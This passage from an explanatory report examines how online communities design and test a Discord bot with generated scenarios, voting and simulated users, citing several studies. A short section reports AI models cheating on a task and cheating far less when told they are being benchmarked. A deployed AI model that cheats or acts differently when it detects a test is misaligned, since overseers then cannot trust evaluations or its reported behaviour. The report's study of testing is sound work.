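| The scenarios helped reveal ways to improve the bot | 6.31 | 1.00 |
| Botender fits well with how I use Discord | 6.14 | 1.57 |
| The bot reflects our community's needs, norms and culture | 6.10 | 0.94 |
| I can easily collaborate with others on the bot | 6.00 | 1.10 |
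| The scenarios helped show where people might disagree | 5.45 | 1.40 |

The statement about disagreement had the lowest score. Some participants said the votes revealed differences that they then discussed, such as whether the bot should be direct or playful. In the gaming offshoot, some members were uneasy about a task that referred to religion, but agreed to deploy it after seeing that the replies were inoffensive. The band's fans found little to argue about because, one of them said, "we all had similar thoughts". That is plausible for three people who knew each other well, but the generator might also have missed the points on which they differed.

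Seeing the bot's replies could also make people hesitate. The close friends considered a proposal for a task called "gaslight", which told the bot to deny plain facts and dismiss people's feelings as irrational. One participant said the group was "hesitant on approving it" after reading the replies. Kuo and colleagues give this as an example of scenarios leading people to decide against a proposal, but they also list "gaslight" among the group's tasks, so the group seems to have deployed it in the end.

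### Pay, quotas and missing comparisons

Each participant received $100. The researchers required everyone to create or edit at least one proposal a day, and each group to deploy at least three tasks suited to its community. The daily requirement added up to 155 contributions over the study, so the total of 137 proposals is not a sign of unusual enthusiasm. Not counting the preinstalled greeting, the band's fans and the hackathon organisers each deployed three tasks, the minimum.

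The other four groups went well beyond three. Payment and novelty may partly explain this, and five days is too short to show whether people would keep maintaining a bot after the novelty wore off.

The field study had no control group. No server wrote prompts together without the generated scenarios, held a workshop, or used a bot configured by one administrator. The high scores could therefore reflect the scenarios, the voting, the pleasure of making something with friends, or the convenience of writing prompts in ordinary language. Several participants praised that convenience, which many other tools also offer.

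The 31 participants made up about 5% of the 594 members. They included everyone on the smallest server but only six of the 429 members on the largest. The other members did not use Botender to design the bot, and the researchers did not ask their opinion of it. Participants who agreed that the bot reflected their community were judging their own work, and a regular who didn't take part might have found the cowboy irritating.

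### What the bot could not do

The bot handled one message at a time. Participants knew this from the start, but several groups deployed tasks that depended on more than one message. One task told the bot to remember the details of people's plans and answer questions about them later. Another told it to imitate a monkey for the next five messages, and a third to greet people in the morning with a summary of the previous day. The friends who played games also wanted it to look up information online. The researchers had tried internet search, but it made generating scenarios too slow.

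The generated scenarios were unlikely to expose such mistakes, because the evaluators had instructions to reject any case that assumed an ability the bot lacked. If the generator had written "What time did we say for the film?", the evaluator would probably have discarded it, although the group needed to see the bot fail to answer. Designers working with the group could have told them that the task would not work, much as UTOPIA's designers built the cost of large screens into the mock-up.

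Tasks could also conflict with each other. In the gaming offshoot, one task had the bot reply to positive messages with something uplifting and a Chinese proverb, while another had it reply to overly positive messages with hostile remarks about the futility of everything. The model has to choose between the two tasks when a message is cheerful. Botender generates scenarios to find flaws in the wording of a task, not conflicts between tasks, and participants asked for scenarios that would show these too.

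Mistakes in these tasks did little harm, partly because the bot could only post replies. Mistakes in moderation are more serious, and some participants wanted future versions to block messages. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a community cannot govern itself by writing prompts alone, because a prompt doesn't guarantee a model's behaviour and the developer's instructions take priority over it. They also think that volunteer moderators lose expertise when they stop applying the rules themselves, and that communities may reword their rules to suit the model.

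Neumann and colleagues offer arguments rather than measurements. Botender partly addresses their objection, because members test a prompt before it takes effect and discuss difficult cases. But a proposal closes once the group deploys it. If members no longer deal with insults themselves, they may have less experience to draw on when they next revise the rule.

### What the results mean for the six predictions

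The studies provide the most evidence on two predictions, that abstract rules leave things out and that concrete cases reveal what is missing. One participant realised from the scenarios that "sometimes I was not writing detailed enough descriptions". Another adjusted the prompt at least once for every proposal after seeing the bot's replies. This fits both predictions, but the researchers did not separate edits that added a forgotten wish from edits that corrected the model's misreading of a clear instruction.

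The survey and the field study together support the claim that scenarios aimed at the weak points of a prompt lead people to notice more problems than ordinary scenarios do. They do not show that either kind of scenario is better than a good discussion, because the survey compared one set of scenarios with another and the field study had no group that only discussed the prompt's wording.

The evidence only indirectly supports the prediction that an exercise should resemble what people already do. Most participants found that Botender fitted in well with how they used Discord, but nobody tried an unfamiliar format for comparison. Survey participants found many faults in prompts for communities they did not belong to, so some problems may be visible without local knowledge. Regular members might have found others, but the survey did not compare them with outsiders.

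Users may not have learned enough about the technology. One participant expected the bot to learn from the votes and improve its replies, "but it didn't", because votes do not change the prompt. The researchers did not test whether participants got better at predicting what the bot would do.

The trial did not test bargaining power, since no group asked for anything that Discord or OpenAI refused. Participants did differ about power within a server. Thirty of the 31 said they would like to continue using Botender. The exception had administrative rights and wanted to remove tasks without waiting for other people's votes.

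A paid trial with daily quotas provides little evidence about whether people drop out of dull or fruitless work. The tasks were often fun and took effect on the server within days, meeting two of Ackoff's conditions for participation. A better test would be to return to the six servers a few months later and count how many people were still editing the bot unpaid.

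## Can a generated scenario do the work of a prototype?

Ehn counted scenarios among UTOPIA's "design-by-doing" methods, along with mock-ups and prototypes. He also thought words could be very effective in design if they led people to tell stories that made sense to all participants. So the Scandinavian tradition gives no reason to reject a scenario merely for being text. But UTOPIA's participants acted out their scenarios with crude mock-ups, while Botender's members read an invented message and the bot's reply, then vote.

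| | Prototype session | Generated scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the situation | Designers and users, usually from the users' own work | A language model, mainly from the wording of the prompt |
| What the participant does | Works on a task and decides on each next step | Judges a finished exchange |
| Where trouble comes from | The user's attempt to do a job | A search for weak wording |
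| How many situations it covers | One or a few in an hour | Five new ones after each edit, plus all the saved cases |
| How well it predicts later behaviour | Depends on how closely the finished program follows the prototype | The reply comes from the real bot, but the next reply may differ |

### Acting and judging

At the Danish local authority, caseworker B thought of a list of reminders by carrying on with her task. Someone reading a story about a caseworker might have had the same idea, but nobody had planned a scenario about reminders.

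The difference matters for bots too. Suppose a generated scenario for the cycling forum contains an angry message about a late delivery of wheels and a soothing reply. A member can easily say whether the reply is polite. If she had waited three weeks for the wheels and written the message herself, she would also know whether she wanted to argue with the bot, write to a moderator or leave the forum.

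Reading a scenario is still a fair test of part of the bot's job. Most people who see a bot's reply in a group channel are bystanders who only read it. A scenario puts members in much the same position, so they can judge whether the bot would annoy them. They are less able to judge how the reply would feel to the person it addresses.

Botender also has a playground, which is closer to a prototype. A member picks a channel, types a message and sees how the bot would reply, without affecting the server. Members can try out a change there and then submit it as a proposal. They choose the words themselves and can try again when a reply surprises them, although the bot doesn't take earlier messages into account.

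Prototype sessions were not fully realistic either, since the caseworkers had to pretend where the prototype fell short. A generated scenario is more realistic in one respect, because the reply comes from the same model and prompt that will run in the channel, whereas UTOPIA's cardboard printer could not print anything.

### Cheap, varied and repeatable

A caseworker covered a single task in an hour with the prototype, whereas members in Botender's field study saved 800 cases in five days, or about 26 each. Members probably thought about most of them for only a few seconds, but no team of designers could have prepared that many situations in that time.

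Some of the situations were also new to the members. One participant valued scenarios "which I may not have thought of myself to create". In the survey comparing Botender's cases with standard test cases, respondents rated Botender's sets higher for covering a comprehensive and diverse range of problems. But the respondents did not belong to the communities, so they could not say which of a community's own problems were missing.

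Members can also rerun a saved case as often as they like. The designers would have needed another hour of B's time to repeat her session, and she would have come back knowing more. The text of a saved case stays the same, so a different reply must come from the new wording, a change of model or chance.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a fault appears in a share *p* of the situations a bot will meet, and members look at *n* situations picked at random. The probability that any one situation doesn't show the fault is 1 − *p*, so the probability that none of them shows it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

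| Share of situations with the fault | Chance that five random cases reveal it | Random cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 14 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |

Five good replies to random messages are therefore weak evidence that a bot works. About one time in twenty, five random messages would fail to reveal even a fault that occurs in 45% of situations.

The formula assumes that the bot gives a bad reply every time a faulty situation comes up. But replies vary, and if the fault occurs in one run out of five, a single reply won't show the fault 80% of the time. If 5% of situations are faulty in this way, a random case reveals the fault with a probability of 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%, and members need to review 299 cases instead of 59.

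Members could also run each case several times. Running 59 cases five times each gives an 87% chance of seeing this fault, while running 295 different cases once each gives 95%. Both approaches produce 295 replies to read, so different cases work better when members are looking for unknown faults. Repeated runs are more useful for a case they already know is important, such as the complaint about photographs. Fourteen runs of that case would give a 95% chance of catching a fault that occurs in one run out of five.

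Botender's pipelines choose cases that target doubtful wording instead of picking them at random. If each targeted case had an independent 40% chance of exposing a particular fault, five cases would reveal it 92% of the time. Five random cases would almost certainly miss the same fault if it affected only one in a thousand ordinary messages.

The formula does not apply to these cases, because *p* is the fault's share of the situations the bot will meet, and targeted cases are not a sample of those situations. The cases are also not independent, because one model generates them all from its reading of the prompt. Suppose the model can detect half of a task's faults and can never detect the other half. Five targeted cases would then find a given fault 46% of the time, and the chance would never exceed 50%, however many cases the model wrote. Random cases from real use take longer, but with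 enough of them members could find any fault that turns up in practice.

### One model in three roles

In the Botender study, GPT-4.1 wrote the cases, played the bot and screened the results, so a single gap in the model's knowledge is more likely to affect every step.

Suppose "nice helmet" is an old insult on the cycling forum, aimed at people who ride without one. A model without this information is unlikely to include the phrase in a test message for the rule "calm heated arguments". If the phrase turns up by chance, the bot will treat it as a compliment and stay silent. The evaluator will then classify the message as friendly and needing no reply, and discard the case. The members get five sensible scenarios about something else, with no sign on the screen that the test missed the insult.

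Whoever chooses the situations also decides what the group will talk about. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviews 59 studies that used scenarios to explore the future of a technology, and quotes an earlier researcher, Selin, who held that scenarios "are always selective and political". The person who writes the situation cards for a design game has the same influence, but players can ask why a card is in the pack.

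Botender's list of possible side effects is reasonable, but a community might care more about keeping members' health problems private or leaving technical questions to experienced members. Botender's code and the instructions for its pipelines are public, so a community with a programmer could change the list. Other communities can enter their own cases by hand.

An operator could also use models from different companies to write the cases, play the bot and screen the results. This should reduce errors specific to one model, but it won't help with tendencies that most models share.

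### Long conversations and simulated users

Botender's bot handles one message at a time, so its scenarios can be one message long. A bot that remembers a conversation can fail in more ways. It might repeat a joke too often, give in to a user who keeps insisting, or build on its own early mistake. If each reply has a 2% chance of containing a fault, the chance of at least one fault in 30 replies is 45%, assuming the replies are independent. They often aren't, because the model reads its earlier replies before writing the next one.

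To test long conversations, developers often have a second language model play the user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 of these simulated users with 451 people. Both groups played customers in the same 165 tasks, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and dealt with the same customer-service model. That model completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and more with most of the general-purpose simulated users, up to 77.8%.

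The simulated customers were easier to deal with than the human ones. When OpenAI's GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% for people. A typical person might write, "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah," while a simulated customer often gave a full name, email address, order number and date straight away. When something went wrong, people complained more openly, while simulated customers tended to suggest another approach.

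More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically, and neither did four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour. Zhou and colleagues also tried telling a model how people behave. In this small test of 50 tasks, some of its behaviour became more human-like, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Simulated users can make a model look better or worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the retail tasks from the same benchmark. Tests with simulated users overrated the customer-service model on moderately difficult tasks and underrated it on hard ones, so developers cannot correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount. Switching the model that played the user changed the success rate by up to nine percentage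 points. The simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Simulated users also exposed different failures from those that people encountered.

Both studies deal with customer service. In the larger one, the human participants were also role-playing, and Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to open-ended social conversation. Botender's generator may also avoid the excessive politeness of the simulated customers, because it is designed to provoke problems. But it still has to predict how a community's members write. A new member of the cycling forum might post "brakes squeal help", and a model might turn this into three tidy sentences that include the make of the bicycle. A bot that handles the tidy version well could still misinterpret the real post.

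### When members write the cases

In *PolicyCraft*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a system that lets the people who write the rules also write the cases. In a three-day study, they asked 68 students in two university classes to draw up rules on using generative AI in their coursework. They randomly divided each class into a group with the full system and a group that could write, edit and discuss rules but had no special tools for cases.

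A student with the full system who doubts a rule describes a situation and says whether the current rule would allow it and whether it should be allowed. Other students vote on whether it should be allowed. If the majority disagrees with the rule, the system warns that the rule may need editing. For example, one rule let students use AI for brainstorming only if the ideas ultimately came from the students themselves. Another student added a use of AI that the rule seemed to forbid but that they thought should be allowed. The other voters agreed, a participant revised the rule, and after further changes it won majority support.

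Asking the two questions separately helps a group tell a badly worded rule from a real disagreement. In Botender, members give the bot's reply a single thumbs up or down, so a thumbs down for the cowboy's reply might mean that the model misread the trigger, the trigger is wrong, or the member dislikes cowboys.

| | Class 1, full system | Class 1, simpler system | Class 2, full system | Class 2, simpler system |
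|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 20 | 22 | 12 | 14 |
| Rules proposed | 19 | 31 | 11 | 19 |
| Rules with majority support | 14 (74%) | 7 (23%) | 8 (73%) | 7 (37%) |
| Average entropy of the votes | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

A rule had majority support if its upvotes exceeded its downvotes by more than half the number of students in the group. Entropy measures how divided the votes were, from 0 if everyone voted the same way to 1 for an even split. A vote of 16 to 4 has an entropy of about 0.72.

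The groups with the full system agreed more in both classes. In the second class, however, the two groups produced almost the same number of supported rules. Their percentages differ mainly because the group with the simpler system also wrote more rules that failed. There were only two groups of each kind, so a few persuasive students could have affected the results.

Students who had taken no part in the process rated the winning rules, and their scores did not differ significantly between the two systems. Some found the rules from the full system clearer, while others found them too detailed to keep track of. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that shared cases help people agree on rules than that they improve the rules.

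The groups with the simpler system also thought about cases, attributing 53% of their new rules and edits to specific ones, compared with 58% for the groups with the full system. The share prompted by another person's case differed more, at 19% with the simpler system and 32% with the full one. Seeing and voting on each other's cases may have helped more than thinking about cases did.

The full system also had AI assistants that could suggest cases and wording, but the 32 students with access to them used them only 26 times. One participant preferred cases from students' own lives because the generated ones were "quite similar and less reliable than real cases". Botender's members, by contrast, relied almost entirely on generated cases. The two studies' rules probably explain part of the difference, because writing a case counted towards the work students had to do for their grade.

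Neither study directly compared cases from members with generated ones. PolicyCraft's cases are also about what people may do, so they cannot show how a language model would apply a rule. Even when a member writes a case for a bot, the bot has to reply to it before anyone can see how it applies the rule.

### When the model changes

A new version of the model can also make earlier tests out of date. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong forum user peralice (2026) gave two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable the same task, which offered a chance to cheat. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. This was a quick test of one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative, but they illustrate how much behaviour can change between versions under the same instructions.

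A new model could affect both parts of a Botender task. It might classify sarcasm as "angry or aggressive language", so the cowboy speaks twice as often, or it might write longer and more earnest replies.

Members who save the cases with their verdicts and reasons have a record of what they wanted that does not depend on any one model. Before switching to a new version of the model, they can run every case on both versions and compare the replies. Designers who used prototypes in the 1980s had nothing comparable, though their programs also did not change on their own.

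When the model changes, members have to review the new replies, because these may be unacceptable even where members voted for the old ones. Reusing generated cases can also make the new model look better than it is. Botender's evaluator kept these cases because the old model's replies exposed a problem. Another model may do better on them even if it makes just as many mistakes overall, because it makes them on other cases. Members should therefore generate new cases with the new model, and compare both models on ordinary messages that nobody chose for their difficulty.

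Operators can often keep an older version for a while, which gives members time to do this. Once the provider withdraws that version, the community can no longer restore the bot it tested.

### When a model can recognise a test

A test also predicts later behaviour poorly if the model acts differently when tested. peralice added a line at the start of the task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

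Botender gives a model less opportunity to distinguish a test from real use, because the bot receives a message and a channel name in both cases. The most likely clue is the wording of the message, since an invented message may be tidier or more dramatic than a real one. A bot that tells jokes also has little to gain from cheating, so this concern is more serious for bots that carry out long tasks or use other people's accounts. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people catch AI systems misbehaving are weakening, but its findings come from frontier models before release, not community bots.

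### Where better cases can come from

Members can supply many cases themselves. When the bot or a human moderator handles something badly, a member could save the message and write a line about what should have happened. Members who dislike writing might get help from a language model. *If You Had to Pitch Your Ideal Software* (Stadler, Katins and colleagues, 2025) asked 30 user-experience specialists and 30 laypeople to describe how a person would use a piece of software, some with a writing assistant and some without. With the assistant's help, the laypeople wrote scenarios comparable to the specialists' in structure and clarity.

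But clear writing is not always an advantage in a test message. Stadler and colleagues mention earlier research in which some participants rejected a writing assistant's suggestions because they felt these encouraged a stereotypical style. For a bot test, the assistant should help explain the incident but leave the original message unchanged, including its spelling mistakes.

Members can also draw messages at random from the community's archive. The detection formula then applies, as long as people keep writing about similar things. Testing on random messages also shows how often the bot interrupts when it should stay silent. Suppose the cycling forum has 1,000 messages and three heated arguments a week. If the bot wrongly reacts to 1% of ordinary messages, it will post about ten unwanted replies a week, or about three for every argument. Scenarios about arguments would rarely expose this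 problem.

Old messages can be private, even when people posted them in a channel that others could read. The member who complained about the photographs might not want a group of volunteers to discuss the complaint again. Members could ask for permission, or change the details while keeping the tone and length. An archive from before the bot arrived also has no conversations where people answer the bot, mock it or try to make it misbehave.

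For the cases that matter most, members should generate several replies. With hundreds of replies to check, they may want a program or a second model to mark them, but Zhou and colleagues found problems with both. Their automatic check compared the final customer records with the expected ones. People judged the service successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and judged it a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those that passed. GPT-5.1 rated the service as more human-like than people did, and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again. A second model could still sort the replies, for example by listing those that changed most after an edit, to show members where to look first. Members should also check a sample of the others.

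The remaining questions have to be tested in a live channel. Members can write a Botender trigger that applies in only one channel. Each live reply shows the name of the task that produced it, so anyone who sees a mistake knows which task to edit. One participant in the Botender study suggested collecting new test cases from people's reactions to the bot's messages on Discord, which would let members report a mistake without opening another website.

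A live trial can take a long time to reveal rare faults. At three heated arguments a week, a trial on the cycling forum would take almost 20 weeks to cover 59 of them. Members could find 59 in the archive in an afternoon, and use the live trial mainly to see how people respond when the bot joins in.

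## What changes when the participants are never in one room?

Members of an online community can generate cases, vote on them and search an archive for more without ever meeting. Loebbecke and Powell (2009) point out in *Unlocking the walled gardens* that participatory design began in places where users and designers met in person. Most other computer projects of the time worked the same way, so the method's founders had little reason to ask which parts of a workshop depended on meeting.

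### What being together made possible

People in a room can refer to things without describing them. UTOPIA's typographer explained cropping by cropping a picture in front of the designers, and the radiology staff could show where a task belonged by moving a note on the map.

Participants in the same room can fix misunderstandings quickly. Caseworker D and the designer beside him worked out on the spot why the heating details were missing from his file. If D had been filling in a questionnaire at home, he might have written "details missing" and moved on.

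A facilitator in the room can see who has not spoken and who looks puzzled or annoyed. The short turns of a future workshop give quiet people a chance to speak, but someone still has to notice when they don't take it.

Trust is harder to attribute to the room itself. Sverre Lysgaard's account of the "workers' collective", which Ehn uses to explain solidarity at work, suggests that trust may have come from working closely together under similar conditions. The collective was an informal organisation through which workers defended themselves against management, and it consisted of shared norms, including what made someone a good workmate or a traitor. Its strength depended on a "we-feeling", which developed because people worked close enough to interact, identified with one another because their conditions were similar, and saw their problems in a similar way.

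If closeness matters because it allows people to interact, members of an online community who chat on the same server every evening may get much of the same benefit. Members are less likely to share similar conditions. On a cycling forum, a moderator who handles fifty complaints a week has a very different experience from a visitor who reads one thread about brakes, and the two may not see the same problems.

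A we-feeling can also shut people out. Regulars who share years of jokes may trust each other completely and build a bot that makes sense only to them.

### What text threads and votes lose

In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) use "grounding" to mean the process by which people establish that they have understood each other. In one recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. Alan asked the whole question at the start, but he could not know that Barbara had understood it until she answered. People constantly look for signs of understanding, such as a nod, an "uh huh", a fitting answer or continued attention. They need to understand each other only well enough for their current purpose.

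People also try to keep their combined effort low, and the medium affects how much effort each step takes. Clark and Brennan list eight properties a medium may have. The table applies them to a workshop and to a text thread on a chat server.

| Property | Workshop | Text thread |
|---|---|---|
| People share the same surroundings | Yes | No |
| They can see each other | Yes | No |
| They can hear each other | Yes | No |
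| A message arrives at about the time its author produces it | Yes | Only if both are online |
| Both sides can send and receive at once | Yes | No |
| Turns stay in order, without other conversations in between | Usually | Often not |
| People can go back to earlier messages | Only through notes or recordings | Yes |
| Authors can revise a message privately before others receive it | No | Yes |

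This suggests that pointing to things and repairing misunderstandings will take more effort in a thread. Suppose members of the cycling forum are discussing the mechanic's blunt warning and the bot's attempt to calm him down, and one member writes, "That's too harsh." She could mean either. In a workshop, she could point to the one she meant, and a puzzled look would prompt her to explain. In a thread, somebody has to notice the ambiguity, type a question and wait, perhaps until the next day, while others go on voting. Many people won't bother to ask, so more misunderstandings will probably go unnoticed.

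Votes provide even less evidence of understanding. If six members give a reply a thumbs up, the prompt's author knows that they liked it, but not whether they did so for the same reason. A member who does not vote may disagree, be undecided or never have opened the page.

In one respect, a thread suits designing a bot better than it would have suited designing tools for page make-up, because the bot's replies are text. Members can quote the exact words they object to or link to a saved case, whereas the typographer could not have put his knife work in a message. *Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks* (Gergle, Kraut and Fussell, 2013) reports that pairs working on a physical task communicate more easily and perform better when they can see a common workspace. Botender's proposal page gives members a common view of the prompt and its cases. It is uncertain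 whether this helps as much, because judging the tone of a reply differs from handling objects.

### Which kinds of work survive distance

Clark and Brennan deal mainly with individual exchanges, whereas *Distance Matters* (Olson and Olson, 2000) covers whole projects. It draws on more than ten years of field and laboratory studies, including observations of teams that shared a project room at nine corporate sites. At one site, six software teams produced twice as much per unit of staff time as the company's average and cut the time to market by two thirds. The teams had also learned a new development method and had no other projects, so sharing a room may explain only part of the gain.

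In the Olsons' laboratory studies, groups of three people who already knew each other had an hour and a half to design an automatic post office. Remote groups with a shared editor and only audio produced worse designs than groups that met in person. Remote groups that also had video produced designs as good as those made in person, but still spent more time clarifying what they meant and organising their work.

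Olson and Olson conclude that remote work has a chance of success if people have a lot of common ground, can divide the work into loosely connected parts, want to collaborate, and are comfortable with the technology. A group of friends on Discord will often meet three of these conditions, though dividing the work is harder. Members can judge a case on their own, but turning ten conflicting judgments into one rule takes a lot of back and forth, much like negotiating the conditions of a commitment in the organisational game.

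Remote teams in the Olsons' field studies reorganised their work over time so that people in different places no longer had to collaborate closely. A community could do the same by letting each member write a separate task for the bot. That may be how the gaming offshoot in the Botender trial ended up with two conflicting tasks for cheerful messages, although Kuo and colleagues did not trace the cause.

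Remote work has become much easier since 2000. The Olsons had seen groups spend the first half of a one-hour meeting getting everyone connected. Fifteen years later, according to *New Fundamentals for CSCW Research*, working at a distance was normal for engineers, researchers and software developers. (CSCW, or computer-supported cooperative work, is the study of how people use computers to work together.)

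Some difficulties remain even where the tools work well. *A "Distance Matters" Paradox* (2022) describes ten months of observation in a remote organisation whose teams collaborated very well internally but struggled to work with other teams. A small group that runs a community's bot could likewise work well together while losing touch with the rest of the community.

### Participatory design at a distance

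Designers were working with online communities long before large language models. *Involving users in the wild* (Hess, Randall and colleagues, 2013) follows a project in which members of an existing online community helped to develop a media centre, a program for playing television, music and films through a computer. The company had about 20,000 registered users. Seventy applied to join a "user parliament", and the company accepted them all. A steering committee of four volunteer moderators, two employees and an outside developer turned the parliament's ideas into requirements. The committee met in person for a two-day workshop, then held weekly telephone calls.

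Participants wrote about 2,000 forum posts in the first three weeks, and the committee struggled to keep up. Only 49 of the 70 participants ever joined the discussions. Activity fell sharply after the first month, while the developer was building the underlying framework and had nothing to show. It recovered after four months, when the company released an early version. Another 141 users then joined, but most only reported errors.

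The weekly calls did not reliably draw out quiet people. The product manager recalled discussions in which two people did 80% of the talking. The dominant voice on the forum was the product manager, whose suggestions, by the manager's own account, users accepted every time.

Hess and colleagues conclude that representatives of a wider online community can be crucial in finding compromises. They also recommend linking discussion more closely to the product and its use. This is easier with a bot, because members can see how a new instruction changes its replies without waiting months for a first version. Botender also shows the votes next to the replies. But if a bot is easy to change, people could make more proposals than anyone has time to read.

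Other projects have combined meetings with writing. Obendorf, Janneck and Finck (2009) describe ten years of work on a groupware system, software that helps people work together. The system began with one group of users and spread to others with different needs. The designers held workshops where users from these settings met, and added written case studies with comments so that the discussions remained available afterwards.

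*Participatory Design in an Open Web Laboratory Owela* reports on designing a feedback service with users through online tools. The paper calls it crucial to find users who will stay committed, preferably throughout the design process. Communities whose members come and go can rarely count on such commitment.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, designers had to move planned in-person workshops online. One was a summer school where teenagers made digital art about their fast-growing rural community. The organisers had planned a week of daily meetings. Instead, two facilitators ran six video sessions of 60 to 90 minutes over two weeks, using a shared online whiteboard. Fifteen teenagers signed up, and eleven, aged 11 to 17, took part throughout.

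Participants could speak, type in the chat, write on the whiteboard or talk privately with a facilitator, and their preferences varied. Some later said they had learned from each other's work, for instance about the difficulties a Muslim girl faced when she wore a hijab. But most kept their cameras off, and they rarely discussed anything with one another. When one boy proposed a poster in support of farmers, others wrote comments on the whiteboard about vegans and eating meat. The facilitators raised these comments with the group, but no discussion followed.

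The teenagers were also reluctant to criticise each other's work. Anonymous notes made it easier, but some were too vague to be useful, and the facilitators could not ask the writers what they meant.

This was one small group, with no face-to-face group for comparison, and teenagers can be quiet in a classroom too. Still, it suggests that people may write down a disagreement without discussing it. If members of a community split over a bot's reply, someone may have to bring the two sides together.

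### Distance, different times and changing members

Online work often combines distance, different working times and changing membership, but each can occur without the others. Six friends on a video call are far apart, but they talk at the same time and know who is there. The day and night staff of a small factory share a workplace and know one another, but they work at different times. A weekly drop-in workshop at a library puts everyone in one room, but different people may come each week.

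Video and shared screens can make up for much of the distance by letting people point at a text, correct each other at once and, if cameras are on, see who is silent. When participants work at different times, they have to wait for answers to their questions, but someone can catch up a week later by reading a saved case and its discussion.

Changing membership is the hardest problem to deal with. Better tools cannot collect the judgment of people who have not joined yet, and they do little to reach those who never post or have already left.

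On the 429-member server in the Botender trial, the default of three upvotes was 0.7% of the members. A majority would need 215 votes, which few volunteer communities could collect for a small change to a greeting. Who the three voters are may matter more than how many others join them. The participants already knew each other well, so three more people like them might have added little.

Newcomers are likely to see the bot differently than established members do. They don't know the jokes behind its replies, and if its job is to greet people, they are the ones it greets. By the time they know the community well enough to vote on a proposal, they may have forgotten what confused them.

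A bot that replies to every third message may ruin a channel for people who only read it, but they don't usually say so, and their silence can be mistaken for approval.

People who leave because of the bot also distort later votes. Suppose 300 of a server's 400 members like the bot and 100 dislike it, an approval rate of 75%. If half of those who dislike it leave, approval rises to 86% (300 of 350), although nobody has changed their mind.

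Votes also go out of date. If 5% of members leave and are replaced each month, and everyone is equally likely to leave, only about 54% of the members who could have voted on a rule will still be there a year later.

UTOPIA also relied on a few representatives, but they shared a trade with the people they represented, and the union knew who its members were and could consult them. The regulars on a public forum may not know who reads it.

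### Reasons to work apart

Participatory designers have worked outside the single workplace for many years. Smith, Huybrechts and colleagues (2025) survey the field's past decade in *Contemporary Participatory Design* and find that participation has become harder, partly because groups are more varied, dispersed and changeable. Participation also no longer fits the timetable of a single project, since different people take part in different ways over time.

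Some designers have responded by staying longer in one place and working with its residents and institutions, as in the Living Labs in Malmö, Sweden, and Genk, Belgium. Smith and colleagues also want designers to consider "implicated" actors, who may be silent or silenced. Forum members who read without posting would be an example.

Working remotely can also let more people take part. Olson and Olson describe an online project where space physicists watched data from instruments around the world and discussed it as it came in. This let students, junior researchers and scientists in developing countries join research campaigns. At Boeing, employees who used to drive for an hour to a meeting began attending from their offices. Participants in both cases still had to be available at the same time. Threads and votes remove that requirement, which helps people who work evenings or live in another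 time zone.

Clark and Brennan point out that people writing email have time to plan and revise, because a pause that would disrupt a conversation goes unnoticed. This should help members who are using a second language or need longer to make up their minds, and nobody can interrupt them. But text does not make everyone equal, as the media centre's forum showed. People who write quickly and confidently can still set the direction of a thread.

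*Wikibench* (2024) shows how members of a very large community can judge cases without meeting. Wikipedia uses AI tools to help moderate its articles, and Wikibench let editors build a collection of examples for evaluating such tools by labelling and discussing cases on Wikipedia. A field study found that the data could capture agreement, disagreement and uncertainty among the editors, who also helped shape how it was collected.

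A record of disagreement is especially useful where membership changes. If the cycling forum stores only the word "allowed" beside the mechanic's warning, a newcomer cannot tell whether everyone agreed or seven members outvoted six. With the votes and arguments also on record, the newcomer can see that the question was close and raise it again. Judging cases on the site also keeps the exercise close to the editors' usual work, as Ehn recommends.

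But labelling by editors leaves out most people who use Wikipedia, because they only read it. And since Wikibench's data are meant for evaluating AI, someone would still have to turn the editors' judgments into instructions for a bot to follow.

### What a community can do about it

Members could begin with an hour's live call in which they introduce themselves, judge a few cases aloud and explain their reasons. They would learn early that a reply one person calls "harsh" may seem "clear" to another, which would make later arguments in the thread easier to follow. The Botender trial also started with an introductory session, but nobody has compared groups that had one with groups that did not. People who join later will miss the session and cannot put questions to a recording, so the community would need to repeat it from time to time.

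Further calls make most sense for disputed cases. Suppose the cycling forum has saved 40 cases, and the votes on six are close. Members could discuss those six in an hour, at ten minutes each, and leave the other 34 to the thread.

These calls need a facilitator. At Boeing, remote meetings worked best when they had a formal structure or a facilitator, who checked regularly with people at other sites and listened for points that needed clarifying. On a forum's call, the facilitator could ask each person in turn and read out comments from members who can't attend. If everyone wrote down a view beforehand, the first speaker would find it harder to sway the rest. The group should then post its reasons in the thread and wait a few days before changing the bot, so that absent members can object.

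Neither kind of call reaches people who never volunteer. To reach them, moderators could invite a small panel at random from the member list. If 43 of a server's 429 members joined recently, a random panel of 12 has about a 72% chance of including at least one newcomer. Moderators can improve on this by drawing separately from each group, for example four newcomers, four people who rarely post and four regulars.

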